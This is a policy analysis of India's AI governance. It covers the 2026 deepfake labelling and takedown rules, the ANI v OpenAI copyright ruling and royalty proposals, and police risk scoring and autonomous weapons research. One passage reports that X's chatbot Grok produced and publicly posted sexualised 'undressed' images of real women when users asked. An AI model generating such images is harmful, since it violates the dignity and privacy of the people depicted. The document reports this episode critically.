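MeitY cited its own three-hour deepfake rules as an argument against a comprehensive AI law, Singh reported. It had just added them to the IT Rules, in February 2026, and they are the closest India has to binding law on AI. The rules can get a fake video off a large platform quickly, but they do much less about the software that made it, and platforms applying them have blocked political posts that appear lawful.

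### From the October draft to the February rules

MeitY published draft rules on 22 October 2025 and the final rules on 10 February 2026, according to *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*, a statement by SFLC.in, a digital rights group in Delhi. The rules took effect on 20 February, giving companies ten days to prepare. The 27th Report, which the committee adopted five weeks later, still calls them a draft.

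The final text's rules on AI are milder than the draft's. The draft covered almost any computer-altered material that looked authentic and required a label across at least a tenth of the picture. The final version exempts ordinary editing and requires only a "prominent" label (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, The Pioneer).

But MeitY also cut the deadlines for removing all unlawful content, whether or not AI had made it, without consulting on the change. CCIA (2026), a trade body for large technology companies, complained that these obligations were missing from the October draft. The Internet Freedom Foundation, which often criticises the same companies, objected that the final rules contained sweeping new prohibitions, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*. The complaint is serious because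 the removal deadlines have since caused far more trouble than the labels.

MeitY also had to correct the rules days after they took effect. Its *Corrigenda* (2026), dated 26 February, added references to the penal code in two places where the rules had cited only the code of criminal procedure.

### What the rules require

Content counts as synthetically generated information if it is audio, images or video made or altered by computer, and it shows a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to think is real. A cartoon of a minister falls outside the definition because nobody would mistake it for film of him. AI-written text is also excluded, as the law firm Freshfields noted, so a fake news article needs no label, though the older removal rules still apply if it is unlawful.

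SCC Online (2026), a legal publisher, lists three exceptions:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or compression, that does not materially change the meaning
- documents, slides and teaching or research material, including illustrative content, unless the result is a false document
- work done solely to improve accessibility, translation, quality or searchability, without altering any material part of the original

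The exceptions are sensible, but there will be disputes over what they cover. For example, a campaign that dubs a candidate's Hindi speech into Tamil in her cloned voice is translating it, but it is also generating new audio, so it probably needs a label.

Services that let people make synthetic content have the heaviest duties. They must use technical measures to stop users from making four kinds of material: sexual abuse, intimate or obscene images; false documents; content that helps someone obtain or make explosives or weapons; and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Anything else that meets the definition needs a visible label, or a spoken notice before an audio clip. Where technically feasible, the service must also embed permanent metadata, including an identifier that traces the file to the tool. It may not offer users a way to remove the label, notice or metadata.

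Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask each uploader whether the content is synthetic. They must then check the answer with technical tools before the post goes live, and label the content if the check confirms that it is synthetic.

MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, gives the old and new deadlines.

| Trigger | Old limit | New limit |
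|---|---|---|
| Court order, or reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about a nude, sexual, morphed or impersonating image | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

### One fake video, from upload to removal

Suppose a man in Pune wants to sell sugar pills as a cure for diabetes, using a fake video of a well-known doctor recommending them. A commercial video generator should block the request because the video would falsely show a real person in a way that could deceive people. He therefore makes it with a free model on his own computer, without using any online service. The file has no label or metadata.

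He uploads the video to Instagram and declares that it is not synthetic. With no metadata to read, Instagram has to rely on detection software. The government has promoted its own detectors, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). The rules require reasonable and proportionate checks but set no minimum accuracy for detectors.

If the software flags the video, a cautious company will block the post. Instagram could argue that a prominent label is enough, since a labelled video no longer deceives anyone. That would be risky because the Gujarat government has told its High Court that platforms should take deepfakes down even when they carry a disclaimer such as "AI Generated".

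If the software misses the video, it goes live without a label and patients start buying the pills. The removal deadlines run from a complaint or an order, so they don't start until somebody notices the video. The doctor can then complain to Instagram directly, and it has two hours to act. Or she can persuade the police or a court to intervene, and Instagram must comply within three hours of receiving their notice.

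In August 2026, Nitin Gadkari, India's roads minister, obtained a Bombay High Court order requiring platforms and search engines to remove deepfakes that linked him to illicit profits from the government's ethanol fuel policy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026). A doctor depicted in a deepfake could seek the same kind of order, but she would have to pay a lawyer while the video was still spreading.

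The official route has another advantage. When a large platform removes something after a court order or government notice, it must also search automatically for identical copies, which it does not have to do after a private complaint. Neither route helps much once people start forwarding the video on WhatsApp, because the company cannot scan encrypted messages.

The man may have committed a crime, but the police still have to find him. Where the law requires it, the rules allow a platform to tell a victim the identity of the user who broke the rules, which would help the doctor sue. SFLC.in objects that the rules set out no procedure for these disclosures, so someone might falsely claim to be a victim in order to identify a critic.

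### Safe harbour as a penalty

The sanction under the rules is the loss of safe harbour, and there is no fine for a missing label. A platform counts as having failed in its duties if it knowingly permits or promotes synthetic content that breaches the rules, or fails to act on it.

This penalty is uneven because losing safe harbour matters only if the post was unlawful. If Instagram fails to label a harmless AI video of a tiger in a shopping centre, nobody has a claim against it. If it leaves up a defamatory deepfake, the victim still has to sue and prove the company's liability under another law. It is also unsettled whether one failure exposes a platform only for the post in question or for everything it hosts, and this uncertainty frightens large companies while doing very little to help an ordinary victim.

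The threat of losing safe harbour worked on X in January 2026, before the new rules existed. Users had been asking Grok, X's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. On 2 January MeitY sent X a notice that gave it 72 hours to report what action it had taken and warned that its safe harbour was at risk. The ministry found X's first reply inadequate. Officials told reporters that by 11 January X had blocked about 3,500 items, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised to follow Indian law. A few days later X restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people.

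Supporters of rules can fairly say that a ministry got a powerful foreign company to change its product in two weeks, faster than any Bill could have passed. But Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and Britain's regulator opened an investigation in the same fortnight, so it is hard to tell whose pressure mattered most. The 3,500 items were also a small part of the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images worldwide in eleven days.

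The episode is weaker evidence that the IT Act covers AI developers. The Act was easy to apply to X because the same business ran both the model and the social network. A company that makes an undressing app but doesn't host users' posts has less to fear from losing safe harbour. X might not have been entitled to that protection either, since section 79 of the Act covers third-party content and Grok had generated these pictures.

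Politicians can also use the threat of losing safe harbour to put pressure on companies. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose the protection unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for Meta's brief removal of Prime Minister Modi's video, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Section 79 contains no duty to apologise, and a committee cannot withdraw the protection, because a court decides whether it applies when somebody brings a case. Still, such a warning is likely to make a company more careful about whose posts it removes.

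### Whether labels survive

Anyone can crop out a visible label, so the rules depend on metadata as a backup, but most metadata is also easily lost. The leading industry standard, Content Credentials, attaches to a file a signed record of which tool made it. Many platforms strip out these records when they compress an upload, and a screen recording creates a new file without one. An invisible watermark is more durable because it is embedded in the pixels or the sound, but a platform needs the right detector to read it, and each AI company tends to have its own.

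Tests from before the Indian rules suggest that platforms often failed to label AI-generated content. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. Indicator, a publication on online deception, posted around 500 AI-generated items across several platforms the same autumn and found labels on roughly 30 per cent. Neither test measured compliance with Indian law, but the platforms were failing to detect content made with well-known commercial tools, which is the easiest kind to detect.

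SFLC.in welcomed the "technical feasibility" limit but rightly thinks that a permanent label is infeasible without an agreed standard. Platforms control whether they preserve the metadata that arrives with a file, so a more useful rule would require them to preserve it and would specify a format. MeitY could write that rule without Parliament.

Labels can also mislead. If most honest creators label their AI-generated videos and fraudsters such as the sugar-pill seller do not, viewers may come to treat any unlabelled video as genuine.

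### Five million blocked posts

Removal has gone further than labelling. Large platforms had a duty to look for copies before the February rules, but they only had to "endeavour" to use automated tools, whereas now they must use them. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. If nearly all of those restrictions came after 20 February, Meta was restricting about as many items each day as it had in those entire six months.

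*What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) traces the surge to single takedown orders that now set off automated sweeps. Meta says it is still refining the system, which finds "100% identical copies". One scam advertisement can have thousands of copies, so a high takedown total does not by itself prove censorship.

More concrete evidence comes from particular posts. Between 29 September and 23 November, Meta blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes posted by the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, and later restored some of them. In its petition to the Delhi High Court, the party says the posts' only common feature was the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. Meta has not accepted that account, and it opposed the petition on 3 December. An official may have ordered the removal of a post containing a widely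 used portrait, and the software may then have matched the portrait wherever it appeared. That would be a technical fault, but a serious one in an election because it would affect posts showing the opposition's best-known politician.

Even perfect matching would cause mistakes. The same clip can be defamatory when a rival posts it and lawful when a journalist posts it to show that it is fake. Software that compares only the files, and not the captions, would flag both posts. Someone who wants to repost a banned deepfake can also avoid a match by trimming a second from it, because the clip is then no longer "exactly identical".

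Short deadlines make human review less likely. Sinha noted that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 links between March and July 2026 through Sahyog, the government's online portal for takedown notices. That is nearly 2,000 a day, and 82 per cent came from state authorities. A reviewer would have three hours to watch the video, work out which of India's laws applies and judge whether the notice is right. A company risks its safe harbour if it refuses a valid notice but risks little if it wrongly removes a lawful post, so most companies will comply and leave the user to complain.

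Users have often been unable to complain effectively because nobody told them who had ordered the removal. The rules require a police notice to come from an officer of at least deputy inspector general rank. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reported that the journalist Sachin Gupta received notices from inspectors, several ranks lower, and that senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about the notices. Surya (2026), in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover*, reported that the news site Newslaundry filed a request for information about Sahyog notices and got no answer.

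### The government's defence of the rules

The government made its best argument for rules in a deepfake case. Vikas Vijay Nair, who brought the public interest petition, argued that the IT Act was inadequate and that India needed a comprehensive regulatory mechanism. The Home Ministry replied that the main challenge was not an absence of law but "inconsistent, partial, or inadequate" compliance by some platforms. The Gujarat High Court largely adopted that view in its order of 10 April, *Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State of Gujarat & Ors* (2026), and told the platforms in the case to join Sahyog.

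The ministry's main example was one platform that had sent formal replies to only 13 of 94 notices since 2024. The same affidavit shows that the platform disabled 864 of the 1,160 links in those notices, or about three-quarters, so its failure was mostly in not sending formal replies. All but one of the notices dated from before 2026, so the figures are of almost no use in judging the new deadlines. LiveLaw reported that X, one of the companies in the case, asked the court in August to modify the order on Sahyog.

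Speed is the other argument for rules, and a good one. MeitY went from draft to binding duties in under four months, and it can replace a failed label standard without waiting for a parliamentary session. By contrast, companies' main duties under the DPDP Act begin nearly four years after Parliament passed it. This comparison makes the ministry look a little better than it should, because most of the delay came after the Act passed, while MeitY was writing rules and deciding when to bring it into force.

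Rules that can be amended quickly are harder to comply with. On 30 March 2026, the day the 27th Report reached Parliament, MeitY published another draft amendment, which its *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) describes as strengthening compliance with the ministry's "clarifications, advisories and directions". The ministry called the changes clarificatory and procedural, but Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* said they were substantive and could expand censorship. The group, which works on free expression and privacy, has reason to worry, because if a platform's safe harbour depended on obeying advisories, MeitY could create a new duty by publishing a letter, without amending a rule.

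### What the IT Act allows

MeitY made the February rules under section 87 of the IT Act, according to the legal directory Chambers. The Act lets the government prescribe guidelines that intermediaries must observe to keep their safe harbour. This gives the government wide power over platforms, but the power has limits that matter for AI.

The AI Governance Guidelines recognised that it is unclear whether an AI company counts as an intermediary. A company that generates videos might, because the definition quoted by Amnesty International (2026) includes anyone who provides "any service with respect to" another person's record. SFLC.in objects that the rules treat AI tools as intermediaries by implication and stretch the category too far. If a court agreed, the labelling and blocking duties would no longer apply to generators, and MeitY could not restore them with a clearer rule. A developer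 who publishes a model for others to download fits the definition even less well. Parliament could impose duties on both generators and these developers with a short statutory provision.

Requiring labels on lawful content is open to a different challenge, because Section 79 deals with liability for unlawful posts and most AI videos are lawful. The government can argue that labelling is ordinary diligence, since a platform that knows which videos are synthetic will find the harmful ones sooner. An opponent would answer that a duty to label millions of lawful videos has little to do with liability for the unlawful ones. The government's argument is reasonable, but the government would not need it if an Act required labelling directly.

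The removal power is the most disputed. Section 69A of the IT Act lets the central government block content on listed grounds, such as national security and public order. It requires written reasons, committee review and, where feasible, a hearing. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld the section partly because of those safeguards. Sahyog notices instead rely on section 79, which covers any unlawful act and prescribes no hearing. Gujarat's advocate general told the High Court that section 79 is not a blocking power but "a liability allocation provision". In practice, a platform that faces liability if it doesn't comply within three hours will treat the notice as an order.

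Parliament required only that platforms remove such material "expeditiously". MeitY interpreted that word as 36 hours and later as three hours. Legislators did not vote on either deadline, although the choice affects what hundreds of millions of people can read.

### The court challenges

The most important ruling on delegated power so far concerns a 2023 rule that let the government appoint a fact-check unit to identify "fake, false or misleading" information about its own business. Platforms that left such posts up risked losing their safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. Two judges disagreed with each other in January 2024, and in September a third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, held that the rule was vague, violated free speech and equality, and went beyond the IT Act. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend that decision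 while it considers the government's appeal, according to The Wire.

The February rules are easier to defend. They protect private people as well as ministers, and most of the categories they ban are already illegal. But the ban on falsely depicting a real person or event depends on whether the depiction is likely to deceive, and an official who orders the removal of a satirical deepfake of a minister may again be judging speech about the government.

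Other courts have ruled both ways. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police notice that had led Meta to block a local news network's Facebook page, and ordered the page restored within 24 hours because the officer lacked authority (Mehta, 2026, *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'*). The court also held that officials must tell the user when they notify a platform. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that the rules don't contain this duty and that the court read it into them as a matter of natural justice.

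By 2 December, MeitY had issued an advisory asking platforms to share takedown notices with affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover section 69A orders, and it shifts the job of informing users from the officials who send notices to the companies that receive them.

Three sets of challenges remain open. Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani filed petitions in the Bombay High Court on 4 February 2026 against Sahyog and the rule behind it, according to Particle.news' *Kunal Kamra, Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay High Court to Halt Sahyog Portal*. In Delhi, the legal news site LiveLaw is challenging the automated-copies rule after Instagram removed its videos about Supreme Court proceedings. The Congress youth wing wants the same rule struck down, and the next hearing in its case is on 18 January 2027. All of these cases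 concern removal, so the labelling duties could survive even if the petitioners win every one.

### The committee's August 2026 report

The committee returned to the subject in its August 2026 action-taken report on fake news. It welcomed MeitY's "draft amendments" on deepfakes and urged the government to bring them before Parliament as soon as possible, The Week reported. The amendments it described would define synthetically generated information, require labels and metadata, and make large platforms identify AI content. Rules that do all of this had already been in force for six months. MeitY probably sent its reply to the committee before February, and nobody seems to have updated it.

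The mistake shows how little Parliament had to do with the rules. Both houses can amend or annul them, but neither had to approve them first. The committee that oversees MeitY could therefore hope that the proposals would "soon become law" even after platforms had blocked millions of posts under the new rules.

The committee's earlier recommendations on fake news were mixed. It wanted software only to flag suspicious content and people to make the decision, but the three-hour limit makes human review very difficult. It also asked the government to examine licensing for people who create AI content. A licence would not stop the man selling sugar pills, because he would not apply for one, and it would let officials decide which satirists may use ordinary editing tools.

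## Whether AI developers should pay for the work they train on

The IT Rules deal with what AI systems produce. The Copyright Act, 1957, which does not mention AI, determines whether developers owe anything for the articles, songs and photographs they train those systems on. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court provisionally held that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could train on a news agency's freely available articles without permission. Seven months earlier, a government panel had proposed that developers pay a compulsory royalty. Only Parliament could impose that royalty, most naturally by amending the Copyright Act.

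### What MeitY told the committee

The committee asked MeitY whether OpenAI had trained its models on copyrighted material without authorisation. According to the Parliament of India, MeitY replied that such companies generally do not disclose their training data, and that some information about it has emerged through lawsuits. Section 52 of the Copyright Act allows "fair dealing" with a work for purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. MeitY said that whether this covers training "remains to be determined by the Indian judiciary".

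In a separate reply, MeitY was more reassuring to creators. It said that existing law discourages the use of copyrighted data without permission, and that the IT Act leaves owners free to enforce their rights whether a person or an AI application does the copying. But this offers creators little assurance until the courts decide whether such use is fair dealing, because owners have no claim against fair dealing.

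The commerce ministry, which is responsible for copyright, had taken a firmer position in February 2024. It said at the time that developers needed permission for commercial uses not covered by the section 52 exceptions, according to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the later royalty plan. But that statement also left open whether the exceptions covered training.

### The Delhi High Court's provisional answer

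The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024, alleging that the company had copied ANI's articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. To train a model, a developer collects a huge amount of text, cuts it into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict missing words until it predicts them well. OpenAI accepted that it stores the text at least temporarily. The Copyright Act treats electronic storage as reproduction, which is the owner's exclusive right, so OpenAI needed an exception.

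In the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), Justice Amit Bansal found an exception in section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". He asked first whether training was a permitted purpose, then whether it was fair.

On the purpose of the use, he noted that Parliament had twice widened the exception since 1957, when it covered only "research or private study". Parliament had expressly limited several neighbouring exceptions to non-commercial use but not this one, so he argued that OpenAI's profits did not exclude it from the exception. He said a company's use could be private, and OpenAI's was because nobody outside the company can read the stored text. He argued that training also counted as research, because courts should read old statutes in the light of new technology, as the Supreme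 Court had done when it admitted a typewriter expert's evidence under an 1872 Act.

Geist (2026) points out in *From CCH to ChatGPT* that much of this reasoning came from Canadian law. Canada's Supreme Court had held that lawyers who copy cases for paying clients are still doing research. The comparison is limited, since a lawyer uses the copy to advise a client, while OpenAI uses its copies to build a product for millions of people. In its appeal, ANI argues that Indian "fair dealing" is narrower than American "fair use" and does not allow commercial exploitation at scale, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI has the stronger argument on the ordinary meaning of the words, because few people would call building ChatGPT a private use.

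Indian courts had never settled on one test for fairness, so the judge chose three factors for this case. He found that OpenAI used the articles only for training, that ChatGPT did not replace ANI's news service, and that the public benefited from ChatGPT. ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or market share.

That finding on harm leaves out the licence fee. ANI had offered OpenAI its content for US$7.5 million in October 2024, and argued that OpenAI was already paying the Associated Press and the Financial Times. If there is a market for training data, ANI loses a sale when a developer trains on its work without paying. The argument is a little circular, since ANI can insist on a fee only if the law requires permission. Still, the judge used the offer only to show that money could compensate ANI later. He then said that having to license work from multiple sources would make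 language models "economically unviable", but cited no figures for the cost of those licences.

ANI's evidence was also weak. It relied on 14 articles published in August and September 2024, after the models' training cut-off dates. The judge considered fair dealing only because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's work in general. He also found that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to the articles. A publisher that could show that a model reproduced its work would have a stronger case.

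The judge refused ANI an interim injunction, and his findings do not bind the court at trial. But interim orders in Indian intellectual property cases often have far more influence than their formal weight suggests, as SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) notes. This one took 20 months and 32 hearings, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, and few publishers will want to wait even longer for a trial.

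Both sides have challenged parts of the ruling. In a filing of 21 November, OpenAI asked the court to hold that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). Justice Bansal had provisionally rejected that argument, treating storage in the United States as the last step in a process that began when OpenAI accessed the articles from India. Both challenges were due before the court on 5 December, and no outcome had been reported by the next day.

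If OpenAI wins on this point, a foreign company could train on Indian journalism without being subject to Indian copyright law, while a start-up training its model in Bengaluru would still have to comply with it. That would work against the government's effort to build an Indian AI industry.

### The government's royalty plan

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which handles copyright within the commerce ministry, set up an eight-member panel on 28 April 2025. It asked the panel to study whether copyright law was adequate and suggest changes, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). The panel set out its plan that December in DPIIT's *One Nation, One License, One Payment* (2025).

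Under the proposed licence, a developer could train on any lawfully accessed copyrighted work without permission. Creators could not withhold their work, but the developer would owe the owner a statutory royalty. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reported that the panel had rejected a broad extension of fair dealing and a free exception for commercial data mining.

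A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect and distribute the royalties. A committee appointed by the government would set the rates, and the courts could review them. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* describes the royalties as linked to revenue and retrospective, so companies that had already trained their models would also owe them. The Hindu reported that developers would start paying only once they commercialised a model.

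Thyagarajan noted in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the panel did not settle whether training was already lawful. It didn't need to, because a new statutory licence would apply however the courts ruled.

The software trade body NASSCOM had one seat on the panel and dissented. It called forced royalties a "tax on innovation", The Hindu reported, and wanted developers to be free to mine openly available content unless its owner had opted out. The panel replied that small creators might lack the means to enforce an opt-out.

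### What a royalty might pay

The figures below are invented to show how a royalty based on revenue works. They assume a rate of 2 per cent, collection costs of 10 per cent, a 60 per cent share for written work and 1.8 million registered texts that all count equally.

| | Start-up | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | ₹50 crore | ₹5,000 crore |
| Royalty | ₹1 crore | ₹100 crore |
| Left after collection costs | ₹0.9 crore | ₹90 crore |
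| Share for written work | ₹0.54 crore | ₹54 crore |
| Payment per text | ₹3 | ₹300 |

The start-up would owe ₹1 crore even in a year when it lost money, because the royalty is a share of revenue, not profit. A journalist with 500 registered articles would get ₹1,500 from the start-up and ₹150,000 from the large developer. ANI's offer to OpenAI, which also covered video and photographs, came to about ₹63 crore at the exchange rate of the time. If that were a yearly fee, ANI alone would take 63 per cent of what the large developer paid.

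The definition of revenue would matter as much as the rate. A search company might use one model to answer questions, place advertisements and draft emails, and nobody can say precisely how much of the company's income came from the model.

Dividing the money is harder still, because a model keeps no record of which article helped with which answer. If every text earned the same payment, somebody could register thousands of machine-written articles and collect on all of them. To prevent that, the law would have to decide whether such articles have copyright, a subject the panel left for its second working paper. The panel had promised that paper by February 2026, but it was still not ready in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

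### Getting paid, refusing and opting out

Creators can fairly say that developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and that writing is just as necessary to a language model. They also fear losing their audience. ANI told the court that ChatGPT's quotes and summaries draw readers away from ANI's website, which is partly funded by advertising.

Blocking a developer's web crawler, the software that collects pages, only partly protects ANI. Its subscribers publish its reports on their own websites, where a developer can still collect them. Justice Bansal answered that the subscribers could block crawlers too. But the subscribers have their own commercial interests, and ANI can't make that choice for them.

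A royalty suits some creators much better than others. A large music label would rather negotiate, and it can credibly threaten to refuse. A Bhojpuri lyricist whom OpenAI will never contact might prefer a share of a common pool. A novelist who doesn't want a model trained on her books would get money she never asked for and lose the right to refuse. *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, from the consumer and competition policy group CUTS, argues that the state should respect a refusal even when the owner has been offered a fair market price.

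Developers argue that copyright protects expression, not facts. Copyright has never stopped anyone from reading a news report and passing on the facts in it, and OpenAI says its models learn from text without being designed to repeat it. The Broadband India Forum, an industry group that supported OpenAI in court, added that developers would otherwise need a licence from every news agency, newspaper and magazine. This is a strong argument against individual licences, but a much weaker one against a single blanket licence, which is meant to avoid negotiating with each publisher.

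The blanket licence offers the most to start-ups. If developers had to buy data through separate deals, the richest companies could outbid everyone else for the best archives. Under DPIIT's plan, a firm of three people could train on the same works as Google and pay nothing until it had something to sell. But the firm would then have to report its revenue and pay a share of it while still spending its investors' money. Arul George Scaria, a law professor whom the court had appointed to assist it, warned that requiring a licence would hold back the language models now being developed in India.

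Exempting small firms would address most of that worry at little cost. In the example, exempting the start-up would reduce the total royalty from ₹101 crore to ₹100 crore.

Others want Parliament to write an exception for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of material. Reddy (2026), in *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, recommends an exception for publicly accessible data, with a right to opt out and commercial licences for proprietary datasets. The EU has had a similar exception since 2019. Reddy's proposal would let the novelist opt out and give developers certainty, without requiring a royalty collective.

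DPIIT's panel thought such an exception would leave creators, especially smaller ones, with little control or compensation, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*. The concern is reasonable because a poet whose verses appear on a hundred fan sites cannot put a notice on each of them. A public register could let her reserve the rights to all her work in one step, wherever it appears, but it would not affect models already trained on it.

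The panel's own plan may not do much better for her. Checking a bank account and sending ₹3 costs more than ₹3, so most of the money would probably go to publishers, labels and agencies with large catalogues. If Parliament wants to support small creators, it could reserve part of the pool for grants or set a minimum payment. If it does neither, the opt-out at least gives them something they can use.

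| Approach | Can a creator refuse? | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair dealing, as the July ruling reads it | Only by keeping crawlers out | No |
| Mining exception with an opt-out | Yes, by reserving the work | Only for reserved or proprietary work |
| Voluntary licensing | Yes | Yes, at a negotiated price |
| DPIIT's blanket licence | No | Yes, at a set rate once it sells a model |

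### Which law would have to change

DPIIT's plan needs an Act of Parliament whichever way the appeals go. If training is fair dealing, developers owe nothing unless Parliament narrows the exception in section 52. If training infringes copyright, Parliament would have to take away owners' right to refuse permission.

The government has tried before to widen a copyright licence without amending the law. In 2016 it issued a memorandum stating that the Copyright Act's statutory licence for broadcasters also covered internet streaming. In a 2019 dispute between the music label Tips and the streaming service Wynk, the Bombay High Court held that the licence covered only radio and television, and that a memorandum could not extend it.

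Parliament would also have to consider the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. It allows countries to permit copying only in "certain special cases" that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its author. A licence covering every work and every developer is hard to call a special case. Such a licence is easier to defend than a free exception because it pays authors, but it also takes away their right to refuse, which weakens the defence.

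The government officials who preferred to amend existing laws have the stronger case on payment, and the obvious law to amend is the Copyright Act. It already contains the fair dealing exception, statutory licences and the rules for royalty societies, and DPIIT knows how to run them. A separate royalty in a comprehensive AI law would invite disputes about which statute prevails. Payment also does not fit the committee's request for a law against misuse, because a company that trains on a published article is not committing fraud or faking a video.

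The July ruling gives them some further support, since a judge applied a 1957 statute to a language model. But he also had to weigh the growth of India's AI industry against the income of its publishers, with very little evidence about either. Legislators are better placed to make that choice, and they could hear from the poets and start-ups as well as from OpenAI and ANI.

Disclosure of training data is a better subject for an AI law. Neither a royalty nor an opt-out works if nobody can check what a developer used, and MeitY told the committee that developers rarely reveal it. Disclosure would also help a regulator investigating a biased model or a patient whose medical file is in a dataset, so the duty should not depend on copyright. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. An Indian law could require one for any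 model sold in India, wherever the developer trained it. If OpenAI wins its argument about overseas servers, DPIIT's royalty would also need to apply to any model sold in India, or foreign developers could avoid paying by training abroad.

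## Whether an AI law should bind the police and the armed forces

Much of the committee's evidence concerns AI systems that the state runs. These can put a person under surveillance, lead to an arrest or help choose a target in war. A law that covers only misuse would not apply to an officer who uses such a system as its designers intended.

### Risk scores in the national police database

On 1 June 2026 all 17,762 of India's police stations were using the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), according to ANI's *17,762 Police Stations Use CCTNS* (2026). The network holds first information reports (FIRs), in which police record an alleged offence, chargesheets and court outcomes. The National Crime Records Bureau is developing CCTNS 2.0, and the Home Ministry gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology a table of the AI features the bureau has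 "envisaged" for it.

Some of the features are clerical, such as a spelling checker and a tool that suggests which sections of the law fit a complaint. Others are predictive. The software would use past crime, local factors such as drug hotspots, and "social or cultural events" to forecast where crimes might happen. It would link cases from different stations and states to one suspect and build a profile of that person. It would also take in lists of offenders and predict "risk scores for entities".

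Suppose the police in Bhopal have named a man in two FIRs after street fights, but no court has convicted him. The software merges his record with that of a burglary suspect in Indore who has the same name and a similar age. The man's score rises, officers visit him more often, and one of them catches him drinking in public. That goes into the database too, and his score rises again. The ministry's table omits what the score predicts, who would see it and how the man could correct it.

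Police lists of offenders may be biased. Indian police keep "history sheets" on people they regard as habitual criminals. In a case brought by the Delhi politician Amanatullah Khan, the Supreme Court noted in May 2024 allegations that police selectively kept these records on people from communities that colonial law had branded as criminal. Software trained on such lists would partly reflect whom the police have chosen to watch.

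Marda and Narayan (2020) found a similar problem in *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, an ethnographic study of how Delhi Police collected data for an earlier crime-mapping system. The records over-represented poor and migrant settlements, so the system was likely to send more patrols there. The study did not measure how many predictions were wrong, and Delhi Police has not published the figures needed to do so.

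Other security agencies have similar plans or already use AI. The Central Reserve Police Force, a national paramilitary force, analyses sentiment on public social media. The Bureau of Immigration told the committee that it used no AI, but its replacement system, due to start in April 2026, would include "intelligent traveler profiling". In November, *Govt to use AI to monitor radicalisation* (Singh, 2026) reported plans for a counter-radicalisation framework that would bring intelligence agencies and the police together with schools, colleges and civil society groups.

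### Weapons that select targets

The Defence Ministry listed lethal autonomous weapon systems among new research areas without giving details. It gave more detail about projects at the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the military's research agency. One laboratory is developing a system to detect, track, identify and lock on to targets automatically. Another has field-tested machine learning for use in missiles. DRDO also expects target-recognition software to help underwater drones, torpedoes and mines detect and classify targets.

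When the committee asked about risks, the ministry replied that machine-learning techniques are "not amenable for verified decision making" and are likely to produce unintended outcomes. Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program will behave correctly for every permitted input, but they usually can't do that for a model that learned from examples. A sonar model could pass thousands of tests and still mistake a fishing trawler for a warship because its training data included no trawler of that type.

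The ministry's answer was "semi-automatic control", in which software makes a recommendation and, presumably, a person decides. This could work for a drone with a good radio link, but radio signals barely travel underwater, so an officer couldn't easily confirm a mine's target. The ministry's preference is therefore much harder to apply to the naval projects than to aircraft.

ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens' crime risk* (2026) brought this evidence to public attention. The article is broadly right but overstates some points.

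| ThePrint's account | Text of the 27th Report |
|---|---|
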